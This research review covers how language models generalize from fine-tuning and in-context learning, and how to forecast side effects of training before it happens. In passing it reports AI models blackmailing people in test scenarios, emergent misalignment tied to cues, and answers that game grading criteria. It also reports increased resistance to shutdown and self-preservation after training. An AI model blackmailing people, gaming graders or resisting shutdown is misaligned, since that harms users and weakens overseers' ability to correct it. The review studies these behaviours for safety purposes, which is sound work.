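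Every fine-tuned model scored above 0.99 when given enough strings, such as 512. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, model families averaged between 0.59 and 0.78. In-context learning also got worse when the language kept the same grammar but used tokens that are rare in pre-training.

The team then changed between one and five rules of the grammar and tested the models on the resulting languages. Fine-tuning lost its advantage, and both methods did well only on the language with a single changed rule, where they performed about equally. This is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning is always the more literal way to learn. It is weaker evidence that models generalize too little, because nothing in the training strings indicated which rules would change, and a person who had learned the original grammar would also have no reason to accept strings from the language with five changed rules.

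### Does a text predictor form overhypotheses?

Children learn to expect that a new noun will name things of one shape. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (Cacioli, 2026) tested whether small transformers learn the same expectation from text alone. The training sentences described 32 invented kinds of object, as in "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing." The first adjective gave the shape, which was the same for every blicket, while the colour and texture varied. Across 120 training runs, the models always preferred the right shape word for nouns they had seen, but for new nouns they were right 50% to 52% of the time, which is chance.

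That contrast is weaker evidence of retrieval without abstraction than it looks, because the main test could not have detected an overhypothesis. The model had to choose which of two shape words went with a new noun, without being given any example of that noun. Even a child with a perfect shape bias would have to guess.

In a more relevant follow-up test, Cacioli put one sentence about a new noun, such as "A zull is a sallo lavo glaven thing", before the query. The correct shape word rose from an average rank of 5.65 to 4.28. But it rose almost as far, to 4.33, when the query was about a different new noun, so the models had only become more likely to repeat a word they had just seen. Even this result is hard to interpret, because the models may have been unable to tell the new nouns apart, which they would need to do to learn about one in particular. Training had never adjusted the internal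 codes for these nouns, and the models' activations for them were almost identical (an average cosine of 0.999).

A different result gives better evidence of literal learning. In one version of the data, some kinds of object had a constant texture instead of a constant shape, and their sentences followed a different template. The models chose the right texture word 98% to 100% of the time when the template was present, but only 14% to 24% of the time when given just the noun. They had apparently tied the answer to the sentence's wording rather than to the kind of object. More varied sentences might have prevented this, since a single template makes the shortcut easy. The largest model had only 25.6 million weights, so the experiment is weak evidence about large pre-trained models.

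### Facts that work in only one direction

The best-known case of a model learning only the literal lesson is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. They trained models on statements of the form "A is B", such as a fictional celebrity's name followed by a description. When given the description, the models couldn't supply the name.

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, repeated the experiment with Gemini 1.5 Flash. After fine-tuning, the model almost never chose the right name from four options, far below chance. It always preferred the names that had appeared as answers during training, whatever the description. When the team put the entire training set in the prompt instead, the same kind of model answered nearly perfectly. It could infer "B is A" from "A is B"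 when the facts were in its prompt, but didn't do so for facts in its weights.

The usual loss helps explain this. Training on "A is B" raises the probability of B given A, but the loss has no term for the probability of A given B. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with models trained on controlled sets of facts. The models understood inverse relations, and their failures came from word order. When the training data included both orders, accuracy was nearly identical in the two directions.

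Later work has reduced the reversal curse but has not shown that models store a single fact they can use in both directions. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) changed the training data and raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy on reversals from near zero to 50%. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) examined models that were also trained to predict hidden earlier words. These models answered in both directions only if they had to predict the first entity during training. Their activations suggested that they stored each fact separately for each direction, so a model can pass a reversal test by learning two literal lessons.

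Lampinen and colleagues found an exception when facts belonged to a larger structure. They took a real hierarchy of animals and objects, replaced its words with nonsense, and fine-tuned the model on short articles about it. The model did better than chance on reversals. Other sentences in the articles may have helped it infer the answer, just as "eagles have wings" helps someone work out that eagles are birds. The model still struggled with categories for which the articles gave only one fact.

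They also found a general remedy, which is to add inferences from the training documents to the training data. Before fine-tuning, a model reads the documents in its prompt and writes out rephrasings, reversals and other conclusions. Fine-tuning on the larger set often did better than in-context learning. The model is good at drawing inferences from text in its prompt, and fine-tuning then only has to store the results.

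### Facts that a model knows but doesn't use

Combining two trained facts is harder than recalling either one. In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) trained models on biomedical and academic facts that were new to the models. For example, they trained models on the facts that the protein IGFBP3 is expressed in the embryo and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3, then asked which drug targets the proteins expressed in the embryo.

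The last column of the table gives the results of an intervention in which the team copied the model's activations for the entity in the question from one layer into another, without adding any information.

| Model and type of fact | Single facts | Two-step questions | Two-step questions, activations moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, biomedical | 99.6% | 12.4% | 50.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, academic | 98.2% | 6.8% | 31.0% |
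| Llama 3.1 8B, biomedical | 98.6% | 18.2% | 45.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, academic | 97.5% | 7.2% | 22.2% |

Moving the activations helped in every model, which suggests that the facts were present but in layers where multi-step reasoning couldn't use them. The percentages in the last column are upper limits, because the team chose the most effective layers after seeing the results. Still, moving the activations helped much more than disturbing them in general ways or asking the model to reason step by step. Dai and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning stops too early. Once a model answers the training questions correctly, the loss is close to zero, so training provides almost no signal to make the facts usable elsewhere.

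Some uses of a new fact are easier. When two trained facts shared an answer and the question asked what they had in common, the same models were right at least 77% of the time. *MedKIT* (2026) also reports that performance with newly trained medical knowledge declined gradually as tasks went from direct recall to more demanding uses. The shape of the decline depended more on the training method than on the model.

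Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, asked which of a model's existing facts support new learning. They assigned each continent an arbitrary animal and fine-tuned models to match places with their continent's animal, such as Paris with "crab". The training data never mentioned continents. A model that learned only the literal lesson would know the animals just for the places it had seen, but one that connected the animals with continents would also answer "crab" for an unseen city such as Munich.

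They repeated this with 70 relations and 11 models. Every model learned its training cases perfectly, but accuracy on new cases varied widely between relations. The best predictor was how well a simple linear classifier could read the original relation, such as the continent, from the model's activations before fine-tuning. Within each model, this measure correlated with accuracy on new cases at 0.87 to 0.92. The model's ability to state the original fact was a worse predictor. The classifier measure's correlation was still 0.70 to 0.82 after controlling for that ability, how common the names were, and the number of answers and examples.

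This makes the idea that a learner projects only some predicates more precise. Even if a model correctly answers questions about two relations, only one of them may support a new generalization. The experiment measured how readable each relation was but didn't change it, so some other property of the relations could be responsible. But the models' errors also suggest that readability matters. When a model gave a wrong animal, the corresponding continent was more often among the linear classifier's top guesses than among the model's own top answers before fine-tuning.

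### Why statements about an assistant can work

Models often miss the consequences of facts they were trained on, so it is surprising that documents about an assistant can change how it behaves. Berglund and colleagues called the general ability "out-of-context reasoning". According to *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026), they defined it as using specific facts from training when the prompt doesn't contain them. Models can also infer descriptions of themselves from behaviour they were trained on. For example, models fine-tuned on insecure code have said that the code they write is insecure.

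Kutasov and colleagues give one of the clearest contrasts between literal and broad learning from data about an assistant. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to a test in which an AI could blackmail someone, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. In a separate experiment, the team trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. Although this material did not resemble the test, training on it reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

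Training on ordinary conversations could also generalize well. In one data set, users faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave them careful advice. Training on three million tokens of this advice improved the test results as much as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios that resembled the test, and the model trained on the advice behaved better on a broader assessment.

The effect can be larger when the documents are part of pre-training. In *Alignment Pretraining*, extra documents about well-behaved AIs lowered a 6.9-billion-parameter model's misalignment score from 45% to 9%. Post-training reduced the difference but did not remove it.

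These documents may work partly because they spell out much of what the model would otherwise have to infer. Thousands of stories and reports show what an honest assistant does in many situations, whereas a single statement that the assistant is honest leaves the model to work that out. Lampinen and colleagues similarly added written-out conclusions to their data. The dispatcher experiment fits this explanation, since documents without worked cases had a much weaker effect. *Believe It or Not* (2025), which tested how to make a model accept invented facts, fits it too. Stating the facts directly and consistently across documents mattered most, while realistic documents and credible sources made less difference.

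Word order may also help. Documents that name Claude first and then describe its behaviour follow the same order as a conversation, where the model is already in the role of Claude and has to produce the behaviour. Researchers could test this with documents that always describe the behaviour first and name the assistant last. If the reversal curse applies, those documents should change the assistant's behaviour less.

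### Behaviour tied to a cue

A model can also generalize what it was trained to do but still do it only under the conditions seen in training. If a behaviour appears in training only alongside a cue, such as a topic, a name or a format, the examples fit both "always do this" and "do this when the cue is present". Adding examples that lack both the cue and the behaviour gives evidence against the first rule but not the second.

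Dubiński and colleagues tested this with recipes in which the fish dishes were harmful and all the others were sound. When 20% of the recipes were harmful, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. In one of these questions, the user is bored on a road trip. When the team changed the road trip to a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. The bad behaviour stayed close to the topic of fish, but it also appeared in answers to a question that doesn't ask for a recipe, so the model had not learned the fully literal rule of giving harmful recipes for fish dishes.

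The effect was larger when GPT-4o was fine-tuned on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the mixture was insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked it to format its answers as Python, the rate rose to 25.0%, and it was still 22.3% when only 20% of the mixture was insecure code.

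These results match the prediction about counterexamples, but the cue was less precise than any rule we would write down. Mentioning a fishing trip was enough to trigger behaviour the model had learned from fish recipes, as the similarity account predicts.

### When good examples strengthen the behaviour

In those mixtures, the bad examples could produce broad misbehaviour on their own, and the good ones confined it. But in *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found a case where the examples with the cue had little effect until they added contrasting examples without it.

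Researchers told a copy of Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German, but earlier research had found that a model can still pick up a trait from such data if it started out as the same model that wrote the data. Training a model on 5,000 of these lists had no visible effect. The researchers then added 100,000 lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. After training on both sets, the model usually replied in German when a prompt mentioned Michael.

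The same pattern appeared with bird names. Michael got archaic names in the examples with the cue, and other users got names still in use in the contrasting examples. A third experiment used a small image classifier. Its cue was a white patch on the digits 0 to 4, which the training data wrongly labelled 7. The table shows how often the trait appeared when the cue was present in new cases.

| Trait | Trained without contrasting examples | Trained with contrasting examples |
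|---|---|---|
| Replies in German | 0% | 72.0% |
| Answers like someone from the nineteenth century (Qwen3-8B) | 8.1% | 71.9% |
| Classifies other digits as 7 | 9.8% | 60.5% |

Without the cue, the traits stayed rare or absent. Extra training doesn't explain the German result, because training on the original 5,000 lists for the same number of steps produced no German. The contrasting examples also had to resemble the others. When general instructions replaced all the ordinary number lists, the German disappeared.

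A two-weight network shows how this could happen. Suppose the first input is 3 when the prompt asks for a list of numbers, the second is 1 when it mentions Michael, and the output is the strength of the trait. Every list written for Michael has inputs (3, 1) and a target of 1. Gradient descent from zero ends at weights of 0.3 and 0.1, so most of the trait comes from the task input. An ordinary question from Michael, with inputs (0, 1), gets an output of only 0.1. If we add lists for other users, with inputs (3, 0) and a target of 0, the only weights that fit both sets of lists are 0 and 1, and the same question from Michael gets the full trait.

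Clarke and colleagues use a similar model with a penalty for moving away from the original weights. For n_p examples with the cue and n_c contrasting ones, the share of the trait that appears on ordinary prompts with the cue is

L = 1 / (1 + c/n_p + c/(a + q × n_c))

Here q measures how closely the contrasting examples match the others, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c describe how strongly the penalty discourages attributing the trait to the task and to the cue, respectively. The task is a much larger part of the input than a name is, so a is much smaller than c. As an illustration, we set a to 50 and c to 1,500, with 5,000 examples that contain the cue. If the contrasting examples match perfectly (q = 1), L rises from 3% with none of them to 37% with 1,000 and 76% with 100,000. If q is 0, L stays at 3% however many we add.

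Bayes' rule predicts the same direction, because the contrasting examples rule out the task and leave the name as the explanation. But it also predicts that a few clear counterexamples should be enough, whereas the German replies became more common as the team added tens of thousands of them. The simple similarity model does worse, because it predicts that more good examples will weaken the trait on every prompt, including Michael's.

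The regression model does not explain some results. The smaller Gemma model learned to reply in German when it was trained on 50,000 or more number lists for Michael and no contrasting examples. Replacing the usual optimizer with plain gradient descent prevented the German replies. With the bird names, the same change left the trait in place but no longer tied to Michael. The language models were also small, with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

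The effect was weaker for misalignment. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on answers that gamed their grading criteria, always with an inoculating instruction that asked for such answers. With that instruction present at test time, 6.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when four fifths of the training set were the model's own honest answers without the instruction. Including the honest answers caused no such increase when the instruction was absent at test time. The 6.7% and 15.7% rates are the highest each run reached during training, so they probably overstate the final rates.

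Developers can use the same kind of contrast to make an unwanted trait depend on an instruction that they won't use after training. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* describes a method that adds an inoculating instruction only to the examples with the unwanted trait and leaves the safe ones unchanged. Even when unique safe examples made up only 1% of the data, repeating them often enough made the trait appear substantially less without the instruction. The trait quickly began to appear without the instruction if bad examples were mixed in with the safe ones. Mistakenly adding the instruction to safe examples did little harm, and sometimes weakened the trait even when the instruction was present. That weakening also fits the account of counterexamples, because a good answer given with the instruction is evidence against the rule that the instruction calls for bad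 ones.

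## Can generalization be forecast before training?

For most of the results so far, researchers trained a model first and looked for an explanation afterwards. Forecasting the result before training is a harder test of an explanation, and it would let developers discard a harmful data set before paying for the training run. Forecasters can reason from a theory and a description of the data alone, examine the model before fine-tuning (for example, by prompting it or recording its activations), or extrapolate from earlier training runs.

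### Training one trait and measuring the rest

Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, tried all three. They chose 24 traits, such as power-seeking, cooperation and caring about animals, and strengthened each one in four ways: describing the trait in a system prompt, putting eight example answers in the prompt, fine-tuning the model on 50 example answers, and using reinforcement learning that rewarded answers showing the trait. The models were Qwen3.5-9B, its base model and the much larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. After each change, a judge model scored the result on all 24 traits.

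Spillover is the change in one measured trait when a different trait is trained. If we train a model to be cooperative and it becomes more narcissistic, that rise is spillover. The team converted the judge's scores to log-odds, so that differences near 0 and 100 would not look too small, and divided them by the standard deviation of the scores for each trait. On this scale, the other traits typically moved about a quarter as far as the trained trait (a median ratio of 0.27), some up and some down.

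The table shows how well several forecasts ranked the spillovers from fine-tuning, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than guessing.

| Information used | Forecast | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Claude Opus 5.5's best predictions | about 0.35 |
| Theory | Correlations between traits in people | 0.32 |
| Untrained model | Qwen3.5-9B's predictions about itself | 0.23 |
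| Untrained model | Effects of system prompts | 0.58 |
| Earlier runs | Average effect of training other traits | 0.58 |
| Earlier runs | The same training on other models | 0.71 |

The team ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so random variation between runs probably lowers all these figures.

### What theory alone predicts

People who score high on honesty and humility tend to score low on narcissism. If a network learns from human text which traits go together, as the persona selection model implies, correlations like this should predict spillover from one trait to another. Hunter and colleagues matched each trait to its nearest human counterpart and had Claude forecast the spillover from known human correlations. The forecasts were better than chance, and their correlation with the observed spillover rose to 0.41 for the 58 cases with the strongest human evidence.

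The human correlations also failed in some striking cases. Fine-tuning on cooperation lowered agreeableness and care for the user by 0.52 each, and raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.84 and punitiveness by 0.62. The correlations had predicted the opposite of all four changes. Helping with a harmful request is one way of cooperating with the person who makes it, which might explain the rise in compliance but not the drop in care for the user. Other surprises included the effects on self-preservation, which rose by 1.10 after training a model to claim that it is sentient and by 0.57 after training on rule-based ethics.

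Spillover between two traits often differs by direction, even though their correlation is the same both ways. Training on honesty and humility lowered narcissism by 0.59, almost exactly the forecast of 0.60. The forecast was the same for the reverse direction, but training on narcissism lowered honesty and humility by only 0.08. Across all pairs of traits, the effects in the two directions had a correlation of only 0.18. An account that gives each pair a single similarity can't predict these differences.

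Claude also made forecasts under nine other sets of instructions. Some required Claude to apply a particular theory, such as simplicity bias, persona selection or the geometry of activations, and two left the method open. The correlations ranged from about 0.21 to 0.35 overall, and no theory clearly improved on forecasting without one. These results partly reflect Claude's skill in applying the theories. The theories also leave a lot open. For example, someone who accepts the persona account still has to decide what kind of character the cooperation examples suggest.

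Reading the training data does not necessarily make people much better at forecasting. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) used an automated search to find 6,575 small data sets that change a model's behaviour in ways a reader would not expect. One contains answers to everyday questions, yet a model trained on it apologises repeatedly when criticised. The team asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the data sets and choose which of eight behaviours each would cause. In 63% of trials, the 21 researchers who passed an attention check chose a behaviour that the data did cause. Random guesses would have been right half the time, because most data sets caused several of the eight behaviours.

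GPT-5.6 Sol was right in 86% of trials, but partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the data sets caused. Giving that answer every time would have scored slightly higher than the researchers did. When only the behaviour the search had targeted counted as correct, the researchers scored 21% and GPT-5.6 Sol 57%, compared with 12.5% by chance, so the model extracted useful information from the examples. The search had favoured data sets whose effects language models failed to predict, so the effects of ordinary data may be easier to predict.

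Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested how well language models forecast the effects of fine-tuning on data that nobody had chosen for surprising results. Given a model, a data set and a type of failure, such as deception or sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user), the forecaster estimated the probability that fine-tuning would increase the failure by more than harmless training does. The main score, AUROC, is the probability that a forecaster ranks a random case in which the failure increased above a random case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5. Seventeen frontier models that read 100 of the training examples scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

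### What the untrained model reveals

The results so far give little sign that models have special insight into how training will change them. Qwen3.5-9B's forecasts of its own spillovers were worse than Claude's. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, models that forecast their own failures scored 0.448, slightly below chance. But those models were weaker than the other forecasters, so they may have been bad at forecasting in general.

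Observing a model's behaviour predicted generalization better than asking the model for a prediction. Instructing a model to be narcissistic in a system prompt also changes its other traits, and these side effects correlated at 0.58 with those of fine-tuning. With eight examples in the prompt instead, the correlation was 0.67 for the base model but only 0.16 for the assistant built from it. The examples failed to strengthen six of the 24 traits in the assistant, compared with two in the base model, so post-training may have made the assistant less likely to imitate them.

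However, the observation has to involve the trait or data that the developer plans to train on. Chen and colleagues measured how often each model showed a failure before training, and this measure alone scored 0.410. It doesn't depend on the data set, so it gives the same forecast for harmful and harmless data.

Activations can supply some of the missing information. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They trained copies of four open models, each copy on one of 49 of these values, and measured how its adherence to the other values changed. To forecast the changes, they calculated the difference between the model's average activations on answers that supported each value and on answers that opposed it. If the differences for two values pointed in similar directions,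 they predicted that training on one value would promote the other.

The best forecasts from activations correlated with the results at 0.45, compared with only 0.05 for forecasts from the similarity of the values' written descriptions. This fits the evidence that a behaviour spreads according to distances inside the model, which may differ from the similarities a person would see in the words. Even the best forecasts were well below the ceiling of about 0.89 that Liu and colleagues estimate for any forecast that uses a single similarity per pair of values. The ceiling is below 1 because one value can affect another more than the reverse.

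A more direct approach is to imitate the effect of the training data. In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) averaged a model's activations over the training examples, then steered the model with a multiple of this average while it answered test questions. (They are not the OpenAI team that found the "toxic persona" feature.) Each of their data sets promoted a favourite animal, place or leader with no apparent reference to it. The table shows how often Qwen3-14B named each favourite.

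| Favourite | Before training | Forecast | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The method took about a fifth as much computing time as fine-tuning and got the direction right in three of the four cases. But it missed most of the increase for Reagan and predicted a rise for New York, where the rate collapsed. The team tried a range of multiples and reported the best result, so forecasts with the multiple fixed in advance could be worse.

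Training on ordinary data, with no hidden preference for New York, reduced that rate to 0.8%, so the collapse probably had little to do with the preference in the data. A forecast based only on what the data promote will miss changes that almost any fine-tuning would cause.

### Changes that almost any training causes

Hunter and colleagues call such changes drift, and estimate it for each trait by averaging the spillover from training on each of the others. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on other traits raised its claims of sentience by 0.72 on average and its compliance with harmful requests by 0.56, and lowered its care for the user by 0.99. Using this average as the forecast, regardless of which trait the developer trains, gives a correlation of 0.58 with actual spillover. That equals the correlation for system prompts and is much higher than Claude's.

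Fine-tuning seems to undo part of the earlier training that made the model an assistant. Across the 24 traits, the drift correlated at 0.88 with the difference between Qwen's base model and the assistant. Some of this could come from extreme scores moving back towards the middle of the scale, but the correlation was still 0.72 after the team corrected for that. Neutral data, which the team designed to teach no particular trait, shifted the traits less, and those shifts correlated with the drift at 0.46.

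Some of the surprising results look less surprising once drift is considered. Cooperation training raised compliance with harmful requests by an average of 0.84 across the three models, but training Qwen on an average trait raised it by 0.56. Drift may also explain why Ye and colleagues found that many data sets increased "resisting shutdown". The untrained model often answered questions about shutdown with disclaimers or stock refusals, and they think fine-tuning made it more willing to engage with the question. This is another reason to compare a trained model with one trained on other data, as well as with the untrained model.

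In the Hunter experiments, the best forecast came from fine-tuning other models on the same data. Its correlation of 0.71 may partly reflect drift that the models share and quirks of the 50 example answers. Ye and colleagues ran their search on a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters, and 72% of the data sets also produced the intended behaviour in all five larger or unrelated models they tried. The share was 84% for data sets whose effects language models had predicted and 53% for the most surprising ones, so another model's results are least reliable when the effect is unexpected.

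A developer may not have results for the same data set. For this case, Chen and colleagues built a forecaster that learns from runs on other data. It combines four numbers in a logistic regression:

- how often the failure appeared in earlier runs
- a language model's rating of how strongly the data encourage that failure
- the highest such rating for any failure
- the untrained model's own failure rate

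The predictor was fitted to results from 12 weaker models and tested on five stronger ones, with data sets that were also new to it. It scored 0.801 and relied mostly on the highest rating for any failure. This suggests that data that strongly encourage one kind of misbehaviour tend to produce other kinds too.

GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well (0.785) when given the same four numbers, but its probabilities were much less accurate. Their average squared error was 0.206, compared with 0.134 for the regression. The failures increased in about 22% of the test cases, so always answering "22%" would have given an error of 0.173. Earlier runs were therefore especially useful for turning a reasonable ranking into usable probabilities. However, the team measured failures with multiple-choice questions, and when it used the forecasts to remove harmful training examples, the benefit in open-ended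 conversations was unclear.

In both studies, forecasts based on earlier runs beat those based on theory. Forecasts from the untrained model varied more, and the better ones simulated the planned training. But forecasting from earlier runs requires runs that resemble the new one, and it doesn't explain their results. A developer would still need a theory to forecast the results of a new kind of data or training method.

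### Learning from examples or from rewards

In experiments by Hunter and colleagues, changing the training method altered spillover more than changing the model did. Spillover from reinforcement learning correlated at only 0.42 with spillover from fine-tuning on example answers. When the method stayed the same, the correlation between different models was 0.71 for fine-tuning and 0.63 for reinforcement learning, so random variation between runs can't easily explain the lower correlation between methods.

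The two methods promoted the same trait but had different side effects. This is a problem for any account that predicts generalization only from the trait the training promotes. Hunter and colleagues conclude that the persona selection model is broadly right about the direction of change, because traits moved in groups that partly resemble human personality. However, they conclude that it does not explain the influence of the method.

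An account based on the full training data is easier to defend, because the two methods also trained the models on different text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote most of the answers used for fine-tuning, while each model wrote its own during reinforcement learning. The source of the answers can affect a model's traits. In an earlier experiment, Hunter and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on answers from three other models, without targeting any trait. The Llama model's traits clearly moved towards the writer's in two cases, with correlations of 0.90 and 0.71, but the third result was no better than chance. Reinforcement learning also makes low-scoring answers less probable, which provides something like counterexamples, and the 50 example answers included none.

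Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by saving the high-scoring answers from a reinforcement learning run and fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on them. If this produces the same side effects as the original run, the text of the answers caused them. If it doesn't, a forecast needs to account for the training method as well as the answers it reinforces.

### A line from one domain to another

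A developer may only want to know, for example, how often a model that gives unsafe medical advice will also give unsafe advice about home repairs. Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice or sycophantic answers from one domain, using many training settings, and found a regular relationship between the rate of the behaviour in that domain and its rate in others.

The percentages bunch up near 0% and 100%, so they do not follow a straight line. A probit transform spreads them out by replacing each rate p with Φ⁻¹(p), the value below which a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies.

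| Rate | 2.3% | 16% | 50% | 84% | 97.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the transform | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

After the transform, the rates lay close to a line:

Φ⁻¹(out-of-domain rate) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(in-domain rate)

The slope β measures how much the behaviour increases outside the training domain as it increases within it, and α sets the height of the line. Transforming a rate of exactly 0% or 100% would give an infinite value, so the team calculated each rate as (k + 0.5)/(n + 1), where k of n answers show the behaviour. For example, if none of 256 answers are unsafe, the rate becomes 0.19% and its transformed value is about −2.9.

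In one set of runs from medical advice to do-it-yourself jobs, the slope was 0.63. Suppose a model in this set gives unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions and 16% of do-it-yourself questions. If further training raises the medical rate to 84%, the transformed medical rate goes from 0 to 1. The transformed do-it-yourself rate should then rise by 0.63, from −1 to −0.37, which corresponds to about 36%. (The slope comes from the experiment, and the starting rates are ours.)

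When Mukherjee and colleagues trained all the layers, different models and settings gave roughly the same line for each pair of domains, relating unsafe advice in the training domain to unsafe advice in the other. Changing the learning rate or penalizing large weights mostly moved a model along this line, so these changes reduced unsafe advice elsewhere mainly by making the model learn less of it in the training domain. This agrees with the earlier result that penalizing weight movement in a small transformer left substantial spillover.

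The team then fitted a line to four models and used R² to measure how well it predicted the fifth. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions only as good as always guessing the fifth model's average. The median R² was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. In seven of the 50 tests for unsafe advice, R² was negative, so the line did worse than guessing the average. The typical error was about ten percentage points for both behaviours, so the higher R² for sycophancy probably reflects a wider range of rates more than closer predictions.

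This is only partly a forecast before training, because the developer has to train the new model to find its in-domain rate. But the line's slope and height come from earlier runs, so the developer can estimate beforehand how much unsafe advice about home repairs will accompany each level of unsafe medical advice.

The line also allows a fair test of the size principle. If more examples narrow the lesson, models trained on larger sets should fall below the line for smaller sets. For one Qwen model, the line stayed roughly the same across training sets of 2,048 to 6,144 examples. This is evidence against strong narrowing, but most of the narrowing should happen with far fewer examples, so a good test would start with a few dozen.

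### Training only some of the layers

The slope of 0.63 came from runs that updated only the first three layers of each model. When Mukherjee and colleagues updated only the last three, the slope fell to 0.37. At this lower slope, raising unsafe medical advice from 50% to 84% would raise unsafe do-it-yourself advice from 16% to about 26%, instead of 36%. The slope for unsafe advice was lower with the last three layers than with the first three in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of the 50 comparisons within a single model.

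A flatter line doesn't guarantee a lower rate, because the line may also be higher. The team therefore compared pairs of runs whose in-domain rates were within two percentage points of each other. Across all 1,450 comparisons, training the last layers reduced unsafe advice in other domains by a median of two points. When both models in a pair gave unsafe answers to at least half of the in-domain questions, the median reduction was 28 points. So restricting training to later layers helps mainly when a model has learned the behaviour well.

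The rate of sycophancy in other domains was about the same as in the training domain, whether the team updated the first layers or the last. This may be because the task is the same in every domain. In the published examples, a user gives their name and states a mistaken belief, and the assistant agrees. A model can follow the rule "agree with the user" without knowing anything about law or medicine. Unsafe advice takes a different form in each domain, because the model has to know what would be dangerous there.

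It is unclear why the choice of layers to train affects unsafe advice. One idea is that early layers contain a general representation of unsafe behaviour, so training them changes that behaviour everywhere. But when Mukherjee and colleagues steered a model's activations, steering the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, and the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The effect also appears in harmless tasks. When the team trained a Qwen model on questions about Wikipedia passages, its accuracy on other texts and languages followed flatter lines if they updated later layers. A forecast based only on the training examples and the model's prior knowledge can't account for this difference, because both are the same whichever layers the developer trains.
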